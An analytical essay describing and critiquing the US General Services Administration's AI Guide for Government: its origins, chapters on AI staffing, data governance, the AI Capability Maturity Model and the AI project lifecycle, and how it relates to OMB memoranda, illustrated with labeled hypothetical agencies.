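# The AI Guide for Government of the US General Services Administration

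## What the guide is, who wrote it and for whom

The *AI Guide for Government* is a free online handbook from the US General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that runs buildings, purchasing and shared technology services for the rest of the federal government. GSA's Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence (AI CoE) wrote it for senior officials who decide how much money and staff their agencies put into artificial intelligence. Readers need no technical training, and agencies don't have to follow its recommendations.

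GSA's *AI Guide for Government* is a website with an introduction and seven chapters, and readers can also print it as one document. A printed copy dated 15 August 2023 has 97 pages. GSA calls the guide "living and evolving", and the first page of the printed copy refers readers to the website for the current text. GSA's *Introduction to the AI Guide for Government* says that the guide has no technical sections "at this time".

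| Chapter | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understanding AI and key terminology | Why agencies need AI, what the main terms mean, six myths |
| 2 | How to structure an organization to embrace AI | Where AI staff should sit and who should support them |
| 3 | Responsible and Trustworthy AI Implementation | Questions about purpose, accountability, harm and monitoring |
| 4 | Developing the AI workforce | Finding, training, keeping and hiring AI staff |
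| 5 | Cultivating Data and Technology | Tools, cloud computing and control over data |
| 6 | AI Capability Maturity | A five-level scale for how developed an agency's AI work is |
| 7 | Solving business challenges with AI | Choosing a use for AI, starting a project and running it |

### The team behind the guide

The AI CoE is one branch of the Centers of Excellence, a GSA program that helps other agencies modernize their computer systems. The White House's Office of American Innovation designed the program and GSA started it in 2017, according to GSA (2019). The program's original specialties were customer experience, contact centers, data analytics, data center modernization and the move to cloud computing.

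GSA's Centers of Excellence program took up AI through its work with the Defense Department. On 25 September 2019 the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which was meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI, became the program's fifth partner agency. Thirteen days later Anil Cheriyan, the head of GSA's Technology Transformation Services, said at a GSA event that the program would add a center for AI, as Federal Times' *GSA Centers of Excellence initiative adding an AI focus* (2019) reported. Cheriyan wanted to learn from the JAIC work and then "reuse all that foundation" at other agencies, according to Nextgov's *GSA Offers More Details on Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence* (2019). At the same event Matt Rose, GSA's lead at the JAIC, listed the obstacles: agencies made little use of data standards and cloud services, and their leaders disliked risk.

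Much of that foundation was administrative. In March 2020 GSA described workshops in which its staff and the JAIC's worked out who should manage which data. Krista Kinnard, then director of the AI CoE, said in GovCIO Media's *Early Successes, Partnerships With GSA AI Center of Excellence Lead* that the team was also helping the JAIC build an office for buying AI and giving technical advice on a shared cloud platform where military developers could build and test AI systems. A second client, the Labor Department, wanted robotic process automation, software that carries out repetitive clerical steps.

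GSA listed an AI Capability Maturity Model and an AI Workforce Model among the products of the partnership's first year. Chapter 6 of the guide presents a maturity model of the same name, so part of this government-wide guide probably comes from a planning tool for a military AI office. In GSA's *Why are we building an AI Guide for Government?*, the team mentions talks with "leaders across the federal government" but names no agency, so it is hard to tell how much other experience went into the guide.

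Congress gave the center a basis in law on 27 December 2020, more than a year after GSA had announced it. The AI in Government Act of 2020, whose text stands in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, creates a program within GSA to "facilitate the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies in the Federal Government" and to "improve cohesion and competency" in its use. The act lists seven duties:

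- bring together people from agencies, industry, federal laboratories, nonprofits and universities to discuss recent developments in AI;
- collect information on agencies' AI programs and pilots and publish it on a public website;
- advise the head of GSA, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the agencies on buying and using AI;
- help agencies apply federal data policies to AI;
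- consult agencies that run AI programs or write standards, such as the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Energy;
- advise the director of OMB on policy for agencies' use of AI;
- advise the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on research and national investment.

None of the seven duties requires a handbook, but the guide fits best under the third, advising agencies. Congress set this part of the act to lapse after five years, in December 2025. Earlier in December 2020, it had written the wider Centers of Excellence program into law on a "reimbursable basis", which means that partner agencies pay GSA for its help, though the guide is free to them.

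The guide is not binding, because another section of the AI in Government Act gave the job of instructing agencies to OMB, the White House office whose memoranda set the rules for how agencies use AI. The act required OMB's director to send every agency head a memorandum on AI. Each agency then had to publish a plan for following it, or state in writing that it did not use AI and did not expect to. The AI CoE could advise OMB on this policy, but the act gave it no power to set policy itself.

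GSA states in the guide that the questions in Chapter 3 "are not official standards or policy" and that answering them does not "ensure compliance with any standards, guidelines, or additional principles". GSA's *AI Capability Maturity* similarly describes the maturity model as "not meant to normatively assess capabilities". An agency that answers every question in Chapter 3 and gives itself the top rating in Chapter 6 could still be in breach of an OMB memorandum.

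### When the guide appeared

GSA's public record gives no launch date for the guide. The AI CoE's page, GSA's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists six updates between March 2020 and September 2023, and none of their titles mentions the guide. The best evidence for an earliest date is GSA's *How We Measure AI Readiness* (2020), posted on 28 October. In it, the team presented the maturity model without referring to any guide, and asked readers who wanted the model's key activities and key questions to request them by email. The team would presumably have linked to a public guide if one had already included that material.

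The earliest dated copy of the full text found so far is the printed copy of 15 August 2023. It links to an executive order that the Federal Register published on 8 December 2020 and to a March 2022 draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards laboratory. The team could have added either link after the guide went online, so the links date only the passages around them. The guide therefore probably first appeared between late October 2020 and mid-August 2023, though the earlier date is less certain.

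Some of the guide's wording is older still. In the GovCIO Media interview, which is undated but seems to come from early 2020, Kinnard argued against the myth that AI will take over human work. Kinnard said the technology is meant to "make low-value tasks faster and easier" and free people for work that needs creativity and critical thinking. Chapter 1 of the guide uses the quoted phrase to answer the same myth.

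### The intended readers

GSA's *Who should read this AI Guide for Government?* lists the guide's intended readers as chief information, data and technology officers, chief financial and procurement officers, program directors, and the "mission leaders" in charge of an agency's main work. These people control budgets, contracts and staff. GSA wants them to be able to decide how much their agency needs to invest in AI, and where and how to deploy it. To do that, they should learn which kinds of problem suit AI, what an agency must have in place before using it, and how to apply it in a single project.

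GSA also expects directors and managers of AI program offices to read the guide. They may delegate projects to other managers, who oversee the choice between building and buying an AI tool and call on the agency's AI experts, if it has any.

The guide does not always address this audience. GSA offers the questions in Chapter 3 to "any team" building an AI system, even one person "playing with data", which is not work that many chief financial officers do. The 2023 print explains the shift. GSA acknowledges that a leader or program manager may not normally think about how to fill gaps in training data or which measure of success to choose, but argues that managing an AI project well means setting up structures that make the whole team, not only the developers, answerable for such choices. On this view, an executive uses the questions to check that others on the team are answering them.

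### Chapter 1: the case for AI, the terms and the myths

In the first section of Chapter 1, GSA argues that agencies take in more data every year and do not get through it. Agencies used to blame shortages of staff, supplies and equipment. Those shortages persist, but GSA argues that no practical increase in these resources would now be enough, because nobody could hire enough people to read millions of pages. It concludes that "the federal government needs AI". The reasoning is plausible for reading and sorting documents, but GSA gives no figures or example from a named agency to support it, and does not say how much of an agency's work is of that kind.

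In the chapter's opening lines, ahead of this argument, the team promises to discuss the main terms without defining them, because neither scientists nor industry agree on definitions. The section on terminology adopts a definition of AI anyway, from the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, part of the yearly series of laws that set defense policy. Under that act AI includes:

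- a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves when it receives data;
- a system, in software or hardware, that solves tasks requiring humanlike perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
- a system that its designers meant to think or act like a human, such as a neural network;
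- a set of techniques, machine learning among them, for approximating a cognitive task;
- a system that its designers meant to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning and acting.

The five descriptions in the definition overlap, and a system has to fit only one of them to count as AI. A spam filter fits the fourth. The definition is less clear about what it excludes. Robotic process automation, the AI CoE's first project at the Labor Department, repeats steps that a person has laid down, and Chapter 1 doesn't settle whether such a project counts. This matters in practice because a December 2022 law requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and relies on the same definition, according to the U.S. Code notes.

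GSA adds that all AI now in use is "narrow", meaning that each system handles a specific task. General-purpose chatbots had already made this claim doubtful by the 2023 print. GSA contrasts narrow AI with artificial general intelligence, which could learn as wide a range of tasks as a human can.

The guide uses "data science" to mean applying analytics or machine learning, together with knowledge of the subject, to reach insights that people can act on. The term matters mostly because later chapters call the people who do an agency's AI work "data science teams".

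Machine learning is the method behind most of what the guide covers. A traditional program follows rules that a person wrote, while a machine learning algorithm extracts patterns from a large body of data. GSA divides the field into three kinds:

- **Supervised learning** uses examples that already carry the right answer, or label. The algorithm makes a prediction, measures its error with a formula called a loss function, and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until the error is small enough. GSA's examples include recognizing pre-cancerous cells and predicting whether a borrower will pay on time.
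- **Unsupervised learning** works on data without labels. It can group similar items (clustering), find relationships between variables (association) or shrink a dataset while keeping its main properties (dimensionality reduction). News sites use it to gather articles on the same story.
- **Reinforcement learning** proceeds by trial and error, and successful sequences of actions become more likely. GSA mentions self-driving cars and the control of heating and cooling in buildings.

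The guide's outline of the types of machine learning is sound as a first sketch, but its lists of applications are careless. The guide lists object recognition under both supervised and unsupervised learning. It puts diagnosis from medical images under unsupervised learning, although a few paragraphs earlier it uses pre-cancerous cells to illustrate supervised learning. It also puts forecasts of sales and stock prices under reinforcement learning, although a forecasting model ordinarily learns from past cases with known outcomes, which is supervised learning. An official who relied on these lists to plan a budget could misjudge whether a project needs labeled data, which takes skilled people a lot of time to produce.

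The chapter ends with six myths and GSA's answers to them. GSA says that AI does not think like a human, because its outputs rest on data and rules that humans prepared. Nor is AI always more objective than people, because the data can carry human biases into the results. GSA also argues that general intelligence is not "just around the corner", because most systems trade performance for generality. It expects AI to replace tasks more than whole occupations. It states that automation has historically created more jobs than it destroyed and that humans and machines together "almost always" outperform either alone, without citing a study for either claim.

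The remaining two myths bear directly on spending. One is that an agency can buy AI products that will work for every purpose. GSA replies that uses and data are often local, so a product may need a lot of customizing, and that an agency's culture, appetite for risk and purchasing process can also be obstacles. The other is that every AI project requires a large team of data scientists. GSA replies that the size of the team depends on how developed the technology is. An agency can buy voice recognition off the shelf, but it needs a small data science team to train an existing algorithm on its own data, and a relatively large one if the method is still being researched. This is probably the most useful passage in the chapter for someone deciding how many people to fund, though working out which of the three cases applies already requires someone who knows the field.

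## How the guide tells an agency to organize people and data and rate its progress

In Chapter 2, GSA recommends that an agency place its AI specialists in its business units, GSA's term for the mission offices, program offices and other parts of an agency that deliver its work. GSA advises centralizing only the tools these specialists use and the legal, security and purchasing help they need. Chapters 4, 5 and 6 build on this arrangement with advice on staff, data and measuring progress.

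### AI staff in the business units

GSA's main reason for putting business units in charge of AI is accountability. A business unit knows the work and answers for its results, so its executives should choose the problem, fund the AI and supervise the people who build it. Each project should start from a specific business problem, with the expected benefits identified early. GSA calls a central group that does AI work for other offices on request "perhaps the most common pitfall". It warns especially against lending out data scientists, because the office responsible for the system then loses control over the people building it. GSA bases this argument on experience with IT offices, some of which discourage program offices from hiring their own technical staff but cannot meet the specialized needs of so many units themselves.

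The recommended structure has three components:

- The Integrated Product Team (IPT) builds and runs an AI product, following the lifecycle steps in Chapter 7. A technical program manager leads it, and most members are AI practitioners and software engineers. It may also include user researchers and people who help staff adapt to new ways of working.
- The Integrated Agency Team (IAT) consists of legal, security, purchasing and finance staff who support the product teams. They answer questions about data rights, license terms and the security measures that a pilot must meet. GSA suggests meeting them at the start, in the middle of planning, and just before the agency invites bids or begins development.
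- The central AI technical resource is a shared office, often under the chief information officer, that supplies computing, development environments and code libraries. It also gives product teams a route to the IAT. Its experts help to select new AI staff but do not go out on loan.

With a shared office, teams don't each have to buy every tool and get security approval for it. GSA also expects the office to cut spending on duplicate computing and to let the agency see all its AI projects and apply common rules to them.

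An agency can build all of this gradually. GSA advises starting with one use of AI compelling enough to impress the leadership, because the first team will probably have to improvise its own infrastructure, which will make it less effective. Success should encourage other units to hire AI staff. As projects multiply, the units share infrastructure, which one of them may still host. The agency moves it to a central office when there is a "critical mass", and GSA says that when this happens "will depend on your agency". A passage on large AI data centers, inserted here in 2025, fits this gradual approach badly.

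An agency can quickly run out of specialists under this arrangement. If an agency with six data scientists and twelve business units assigns each data scientist to a different unit, six units go without, and no data scientist has a colleague close by to check a model or take over when someone leaves. With a central pool, the agency could put three people on the most urgent project and move them when it ended. GSA's gradual path limits the problem, since units add staff only as fast as the agency can manage, but it does not help a unit that needs a specialist for two months.

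Agencies struggle to get access to such specialists. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, studied AI purchasing at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), lists access to experts among six areas of difficulty that all five agencies shared. GAO found that some officials had trouble finding data scientists or other technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. The study did not compare central pools with staff in business units, so it doesn't show which works better. But GSA's objection to lending specialists is much weaker for evaluating a proposal, which is a short, occasional job, than for a system that a business unit will have to run for years.

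The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried a central group, the AI Corps. It began recruiting in February 2024 and by June had hired the first 10 of a planned 50 experts to work across the department's operations, as Nextgov's *DHS hires initial cohort of 10 to join its AI Corps* (2024) reported. A March 2026 update to BABL AI's *DHS Launches AI Corps with First 10 Expert Hires* (2024) cites unnamed reports that the department had effectively disbanded the corps as a central unit during wider staff cuts. If so, the cuts could explain its end even if the design was sound. The Secret Service, which is part of DHS, has begun recruiting for an AI working group modeled on the corps, according to FedScoop.

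### How the advice fits with OMB's rules

According to Chapter 2, the chief information, data and information security officers should set up the shared resource with the purchasing, privacy and legal offices. The chapter does not mention a Chief AI Officer, a post that OMB requires at every agency. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) gave agency heads 60 days from 3 April 2025 to fill the post. He also gave the larger agencies 90 days to convene an AI governance board. An official at deputy secretary level or the equivalent chairs the board, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. The Chief AI Officer post dates from the Biden administration, and at least 57 agencies had filled it by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

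The guide and the memorandum mostly cover different matters. OMB assigns responsibility for overseeing an agency's AI policy, keeping the inventory of its AI uses and making sure that risky uses meet minimum safeguards, while GSA advises on who should employ the people building the systems. An agency can therefore have a Chief AI Officer and a governance board without a central pool of data scientists. The two documents take a similar approach to accepting risk. Vought tells agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of an AI use, and encourages them to pick officials who are accountable for the use's mission outcome.

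In Chapter 2, business executives judge whether AI is worth paying for, but their decision is not always final. Under M-25-21, an agency must stop a "high-impact" use that does not meet the minimum practices, unless the Chief AI Officer grants a waiver. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. A business unit could therefore follow Chapter 2 and still have to shut down its project. Chapter 2 should at least tell readers that this authority exists.

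AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an unofficial copy of the memorandum, includes definitions that exclude robotic process automation from AI for OMB's purposes. Chapter 1 of the guide leaves open whether such automation counts as AI.

GSA's own organization combines the two approaches. In *AI strategies and compliance plan*, Zachary Whitman (2025) wrote that one GSA official is both Chief Data Officer and Chief AI Officer and co-chairs the governance board. Staff share a central data platform and a central service for generative AI, much as Chapter 2 recommends. A committee with members from ten offices also reviews every request to use AI, which is tighter central control than Chapter 2 describes.

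### Finding and keeping AI staff

Chapter 4 describes four main roles in a product team:

- a data analyst answers routine operational questions with established methods;
- a data engineer builds AI tools that are accurate, reliable and able to work at scale;
- a data scientist designs models, and usually has an advanced technical degree or a lot of specialized experience;
- a technical program manager runs the team, a management job in which a technical background helps.

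Other people connect the team to the rest of the agency. An AI champion argues for the project and makes sure others understand it. A project sponsor decides whether it goes ahead, and someone from the program office explains how the work is done day to day. A project manager keeps the project moving, and a business analyst contributes knowledge of finances and data. GSA warns that even a technically skilled team will fail if it misunderstands the problem or lacks the program office's support.

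GSA advises leaders to look for talent among their own staff first, starting with existing analytics teams. Promising signs include backing up arguments with data, being comfortable with statistics, writing Excel macros, learning to program and knowing the agency's data well. This is an easy way to find people worth training. But someone who writes macros may still need a lot of training before they can judge whether a model works, and GSA does not estimate how much.

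The chapter gives three situations in which an agency should consider outside help:

- it has struggled to attract, train or keep data scientists;
- it has a limited use for AI that needs niche skills not worth developing in-house;
- it wants to test an idea quickly before investing in its own staff.

GSA points out that maintaining a system can take the same niche skills as building it, so an agency may depend on a vendor for as long as the system runs. The chapter also suggests having an agency's own staff test a vendor's product before the agency commits money. This requires in-house expertise, as does evaluating proposals, which gave officials trouble in GAO's study, so an agency that hires a vendor still needs a few specialists, though fewer than it would otherwise.

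GSA relies on the mission and working conditions to keep specialists. It says that the government "cannot compete with private industry on salary and bonuses" but can offer meaningful work that exists nowhere else. Specialists will still leave if they lack the tools to practice AI, even if they love the mission. Good tools will not keep them if their work does not seem to serve the mission, since they could earn more elsewhere. This argument connects to Chapter 2, where business units provide the mission and the central resource provides the tools.

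GSA also recommends conferences, exchanges with companies and universities, and tuition payments for both part-time and full-time degrees. Employees would commit to stay longer in return for the costlier full-time degrees. The reasoning is sensible, but GSA gives no figures on why AI staff leave. Agencies do have some control over pay. Whitman lists special pay rates among the means GSA uses to compete for AI talent.

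### Control over data

Chapter 5 begins with a short survey of tools. It recommends cloud computing for agencies with little computing power of their own, and notes that it can be cheaper when the need is brief and irregular. Most of the chapter's practical advice is about data governance, meaning who has authority over an agency's data and how they use it.

The legal basis is the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, or Evidence Act, which requires every executive branch agency to have a Chief Data Officer. OMB's memorandum on carrying out the act, M-19-23, told each agency to set up a data governance body under that officer by September 2019. GSA suggests dividing the work among three tiers:

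- a steering committee, with the Chief Data Officer in the chair, decides on policy and resources;
- an advisory group gathers needs from across the agency, works out solutions and prepares decisions for the committee;
- working groups of practitioners bring specific problems to the advisory group.

Only the top tier comes from OMB's instructions, and agencies may combine the functions differently. The tiers are meant to speed up decisions. For example, if a working group wants two offices to record dates in the same format, the advisory group can probably settle it, but the steering committee has to find the money if the change means replacing a database. GSA advises sending a decision upward only when it crosses a set threshold, such as a level of cost or effort, and lets each agency choose the threshold.

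For individual datasets, GSA recommends a data card, a standard description that accompanies the data. Its main fields are:

- the source of the data and the organization that collected it;
- format, size and how often new data arrive;
- required security controls;
- any processing that has already changed the data;
- contacts for the suppliers, owners and stewards;
- the contents, including the meaning of each variable and any constraints.

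With this information, staff can find a dataset and judge whether it suits their project without tracking down the person who made it. Agencies can add fields, and GSA suggests doing so for sensitive data. The basic list has no field for groups of people missing from the data, although GSA tells teams in Chapter 3 to check their datasets for bias. An agency that wants the card to help with that check should add such a field.

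### Rating an agency's progress

GSA's *Organizational maturity areas* describes the five levels of Chapter 6's AI Capability Maturity Model (AI CMM) from two points of view. The view from the top, for executives, borrows from Capability Maturity Model Integration, an established system for rating how well organizations manage their processes. The levels in this view run from unpredictable work, through documented and standardized processes, to measured results and continuous improvement. The view from below, for program managers, describes who organizes the work, from individuals acting on their own to activities organized around the whole agency's strategy.

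GSA's *Operational maturity areas* applies the five levels to seven functions:

- PeopleOps: recruiting, training, keeping and organizing AI staff;
- CloudOps: providing storage and computing in the cloud;
- SecOps: securing code, systems and data;
- DevOps: moving software from development through testing into use, and managing it there;
- DataOps: helping staff find, obtain and use data;
- MLOps: testing, deploying and maintaining machine learning models;
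- AIOps: choosing AI projects and giving them resources.

Each function has its own sequence of milestones. Those for data and for models show how the scale works. The GPUs in the MLOps column are chips that speed up the training of many models.

| Level, from the top and from below | DataOps | MLOps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial or ad hoc; individual | Staff keep "shoeboxes" of data on their own machines, where others cannot find them, and copy files from one machine to another | Staff choose models and methods ad hoc and keep no record |
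| 2. Repeatable; team project | Routine data sources are available and well documented, but finding new data is ad hoc; exploratory analysis begins | Teams have methods for documenting experiments and the choice of model; use of GPUs begins |
| 3. Defined; program | Data management has explicit engineering support; a data pipeline exists | A catalog of models and methods exists; past experience guides the match between model and task; teams measure accuracy and speed |
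| 4. Managed; portfolio | Staff can add data sources and prepare datasets for machine learning themselves | Teams make more use of GPUs on servers; software automates the selection, testing and evaluation of models |
| 5. Optimized; enterprise | Staff across all organizations can find and use data securely, with measures of business use and compliance | Teams use GPUs at very large scale; they collect feedback and continuously update models |

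When AI CoE staff help an agency apply the model, they interview people, research the current state of the agency's work and assign a level in each of the seven areas. According to GSA, the agency receives a report, a technology roadmap and an investment plan. An agency working alone has the model's levels and, for each area, short lists of key activities and questions.

A hypothetical agency issues fishing permits. Its engineers maintain a pipeline that delivers clean application records every night, so the agency is at level 3 in DataOps. Two analysts have each built a model to flag incomplete applications, but neither recorded the methods they tried or the reasons for their final choice, so the agency is at level 1 in MLOps.

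To reach level 2 in MLOps, the analysts must document their experiments and how they chose their models. GSA's first key activity for MLOps is to build the resources for this documentation, and its second is to use the records to improve later models. The records could then grow into the catalog that level 3 requires. In DataOps, the next step is to let staff add and prepare data themselves. GSA doesn't say which step comes first, but it notes that the areas generally depend on one another. Documentation is the better first step here, because easier access to data would mainly help the analysts build more models that nobody can retrace.

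Some of the ladder's advice is also poor for the agency in this example. Level 2 includes starting to use GPUs, but a small model that sorts permit applications could run on an ordinary laptop. GSA gives no scoring rule for deciding whether analysts who document their work but buy no GPUs have reached level 2. It also doesn't say how many teams must meet a milestone before the whole agency has met it. Two assessors could reasonably give the same agency different ratings, and GSA offers no evidence of how often that happens or whether agencies with higher ratings get better results. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federal research centers, describes a rival model in *A Roadmap for Successful AI Adoption* (2024) that at least comes with metrics and an assessment tool.

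A larger problem is that most milestones concern process and automation. In SecOps, for instance, a person approves code after automated security checks at level 3, while at level 4 the approval is automatic too. The rating goes up whether or not the faster process is safe. Some milestones concern how well the AI works. MLOps includes accuracy at level 3, and AIOps calls for an evaluation of every AI product at level 4. But none of the 35 sets of milestones mentions bias, appeals or harm to the public. The permit agency could reach the top MLOps level with a model that wrongly flags applications from people with limited English far more often than other people's.

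GSA partly answers this criticism by stating that the model does not "normatively assess capabilities". A planning aid does not need a passing score, and an agency can use the model's levels to start discussing what it lacks. However, GSA also wants decision makers to use the results to choose investments. This assumes that a higher level is worth paying for, a value judgment for which GSA gives no evidence.

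The guide's maturity scales also cover less than OMB now asks agencies to assess. M-25-21 requires the larger agencies to publish an AI strategy that assesses their current AI maturity. AGORA's copy of the memo defines that maturity as an agency's capacity to adopt AI successfully and responsibly, manage its risks and comply with the law. An AI CMM rating would supply only part of that assessment. In GSA's own strategy, Whitman assesses the agency's maturity in prose, without the model's levels or seven areas, though the strategy recommends the *AI Guide for Government* as a resource.

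A more recent maturity model covers more of OMB's definition. CNA (2025), a nonprofit research organization, published it in May 2025 for federal, state and local agencies. It has five domains and 450 milestones, and an agency records both its current level and its target for each topic. The topics include appeals, measures of bias, performance testing, incident reporting and risk tolerance. An agency that wants to know whether its AI treats people fairly would get more help from this list than from the AI CMM, but it would have to work through many more milestones. CNA's model also relies on self-assessment, and CNA provides no validation study to support its description of the results as "defensible and justifiable for any audience."

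It is unclear whether CNA drew on GSA's work. CNA says its model is based on "key government guidance documents and industry literature" and does not name GSA in its summary. Both models cover data, computing and staff, but almost any such model would, so the overlap is weak evidence of borrowing.

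## How the guide takes an AI project from problem to monitored system

Chapter 7 covers a single AI project, from choosing a problem to monitoring a working system. GSA uses the term "use case" for a specific problem that AI might solve, and advises agencies to start with one of limited scope.

### Choosing the problem

GSA recommends a first use case that matters to the agency's mission, has plenty of data that staff can access, and has an executive willing to champion it. A use case might matter, for instance, because a performance measure is far short of its target. GSA also advises the team to find out what companies already sell and to interview the people who would use the system, because leaders and developers too often build solutions to problems that don't exist.

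The agency then ranks its candidates by three factors:

- impact: the size of the problem, and how much the model's output would affect the mission and performance measures;
- effort: the work of obtaining and cleaning the data, the complexity of the model, and the cost;
- fit: whether the project suits the unit's priorities and existing systems, and whether the unit can keep funding and staffing it.

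In an invented example, a benefits agency receives 10,000 disability claims a month. Clerks read each claim and send it to one of three queues: routine, medical review or urgent hardship. They choose the wrong queue for 12 percent of claims, and those claims wait about three weeks before anyone moves them. The agency is considering two models, one to sort claims and one to detect fraud. Fraud detection rates higher on impact because fraud costs the agency more money. But the agency has only 300 confirmed fraud cases to train a model on, and its investigators have no time to follow up more alerts. The agency chooses the sorting model because it rates better on effort and fit.

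Another agency could reasonably choose fraud detection, since GSA doesn't say how to weigh the three factors. More seriously, none of them covers the harm a model does when it is wrong. A false fraud alert could cut off someone's income, while a badly sorted claim is delayed. The ranking should account for that difference, but GSA mostly leaves harm to the questions in Chapter 3.

### The seven steps

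GSA's *Understanding and managing the AI lifecycle* divides an AI project into seven steps in three phases, with teams returning to each step many times.

The design phase starts with understanding the problem (step 1). The team sets objectives, defines the result it wants and decides whether AI can deliver it. Managers at the benefits agency want faster sorting, but interviews show that the clerks already sort quickly and that delays occur when claims go to the wrong queue. The team therefore aims to cut missorted claims from 12 percent to 5 percent. It considers a clearer claim form as an alternative to AI, but finds that most errors come from long written descriptions that checkboxes could not replace.

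In step 2 the team gathers and explores data. It collects 240,000 claims from the past two years and finds that the records show the queue a clerk first chose, not the one that finally handled the claim. A model trained on these records would learn the clerks' mistakes, so the team also has to find the transfer records. In step 3 the team turns the raw data into a form a model can use, which GSA says is often the hardest and slowest part of the lifecycle. The team scans the paper claims into text and throws out the handwritten ones the scanner garbles.

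The development phase consists of modeling (step 4), in which the team trains and compares many models, and evaluation (step 5), in which it tests the best of them on new data. The benefits team tests its preferred model on 5,000 claims that it did not use in training. The model sorts 250 of them wrongly, which is exactly 5 percent. But when the team counts handwritten claims separately, it finds 95 errors in 500, or 19 percent, against 3.4 percent for typed claims. This happened because in step 3 the team threw out most of the handwritten claims the model could have learned from. The team buys better software for reading handwriting, restores the discarded claims and retrains the model. It then tests on a fresh set of claims, because the first set has already influenced its choices. The error rate falls to 7 percent on handwritten claims and to about 4 percent overall.

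In the deployment phase, the team moves the model into production, where it handles live claims (step 6), and monitors its output (step 7). GSA warns that a model can "drift", meaning its performance changes over time. Seven months after launch, Congress opens the benefit to people with a wider range of illnesses. Claims now contain descriptions that were not in the model's training data, and its sorting error rate rises to 9 percent. The team returns to step 2 for new examples and retrains the model. If Congress had also created a fourth queue, the team would have had to start again at step 1.

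The agency notices the rise only because clerks re-sort a sample of claims by hand every month. GSA calls for "rigorous and continuous monitoring" but leaves each team to decide how often to check and how much drift to tolerate.

### From pilot to production

Before a full launch, GSA's *Starting an AI project* recommends a prototype that the agency's own staff build without a vendor. It lets leaders see some value before they commit much money, and shows which steps need outside help. If a pilot then meets measurable targets, the agency can move to production. A pilot deliberately shrinks the problem, so the requirements for the full system also have to cover how staff will evaluate, use and update the model's results. GSA considers three questions most important at this point:

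- Which part of the organization will run the product from day to day?
- How will the agency extend it from the pilot to the whole organization?
- When will the agency no longer need the results, and who will judge that?

If the benefits agency ran its pilot in one regional office, the rollout plan would have to allow for regions where far more people apply on paper. The claims division would own the full system. The agency might retire the model once a new online form collects answers that software can sort by simple rules.

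The third question covers a system that nobody needs any longer, but not one that works badly. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the memorandum on buying AI known as M-25-22, tells agencies to set criteria for retiring a system where practicable, and mentions model performance as a possible reason to reconsider its use.

Leaving the pilot stage can also bring legal duties that Chapter 7 doesn't mention. Under M-25-21, OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from its minimum practices for high-impact AI if the Chief AI Officer certifies them and people can opt out where possible. The full system doesn't get this exemption. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding requests for critical benefits. The benefits agency could argue that its model only picks a queue and that a person decides the claim.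 An official would have to submit that argument in writing to the Chief AI Officer. The urgent hardship queue weakens the argument, because the model's choice affects who gets paid first.

### Build or buy

GSA favors building AI systems over buying them for an agency's core mission. Mission offices sometimes have needs that no commercial customer shares, so standard products are less likely to fit. Even a product that fits would leave a core function dependent on an outside company, which GSA considers "a major operating risk". GSA expects standard tools to work well for routine business functions, because their needs are closer to those of private firms, but it still wants government specialists to choose the tools.

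GSA applies the same reasoning to contractors. They can train government staff early on, but an agency should not hand its core capabilities over to them entirely.

Most projects include some parts an agency should build and others it can buy. Sorting disability claims is core work for the benefits agency, so under this advice it should build the sorting model. Banks and insurers also need to read handwriting, so the agency can buy that part. The rule is less helpful to an agency that has no data scientists to build its core systems. GSA acknowledges that the decision also depends on a team's abilities, but such an agency would still have to hire first or accept the risk.

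### What to put in the contract

GSA describes two ways for an agency to tell bidders what it wants, both of which let the contractor decide how to do the work. A statement of objectives gives only the goal, which suits a prototype. A performance work statement adds measurable standards, which suits a product that the agency understands well enough to use widely. For its handwriting software, the benefits agency might begin with the objective "make paper claims readable by computer". After the pilot, it could require the software to read 98 percent of words correctly.

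GSA also advises agencies to include technical tests in the competition, so that their own specialists can check whether a product works in their circumstances. The contract should require the complete source code, the list of unfinished work and, at a minimum, the government's right to use what it paid for, so that another team can take over later. This is good advice for custom software, but a company that sells the same handwriting-recognition software to thousands of customers will probably refuse to hand over its code.

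Testing after the award also depends on the contract. According to GSA, vendors tend to deliver models to the government as black boxes to protect their intellectual property. An agency that wants to test a model must therefore require testability before it signs the contract.

OMB has since required much of this. For solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, and vendors must provide the access and time to do so. If the agency runs the evaluation itself, it must use test data it has defined, which the vendor should not be able to see. Otherwise the vendor could tune its product to the test claims and score well without sorting new claims any better.

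### Four kinds of test

GSA distinguishes four levels of test and evaluation. The right-hand column applies them to the invented project.

| Test | What the team examines | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How often the model is wrong, how serious its mistakes are, and any evidence of bias | Errors on new claims, with typed and handwritten claims counted separately |
| Integrated system | Whether performance changes inside the real system, and whether the model adds delays, errors or too much computing | Whether scanned claims reach the model intact and staff can still open files quickly |
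| Operational | Effect on the mission, reliability, ease of use, and ability to withstand and recover from threats | Whether people in hardship get decisions sooner |
| Ethical | Whether the system does only what it is supposed to do | Left to the agency to work out |

The levels matter because a system that passes one can still fail the next. The sorting model could be fast and accurate but still not help anyone in hardship if the urgent queue has too few staff to handle its claims.

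The ethical test is the weakest part of the scheme. GSA gives it one sentence, which begins "Depending on the AI solution's purpose" and contains no measure or method. The bias question listed under model testing is more useful, though a team could answer it with a single average and miss the problem with handwriting.

### The questions about responsible AI

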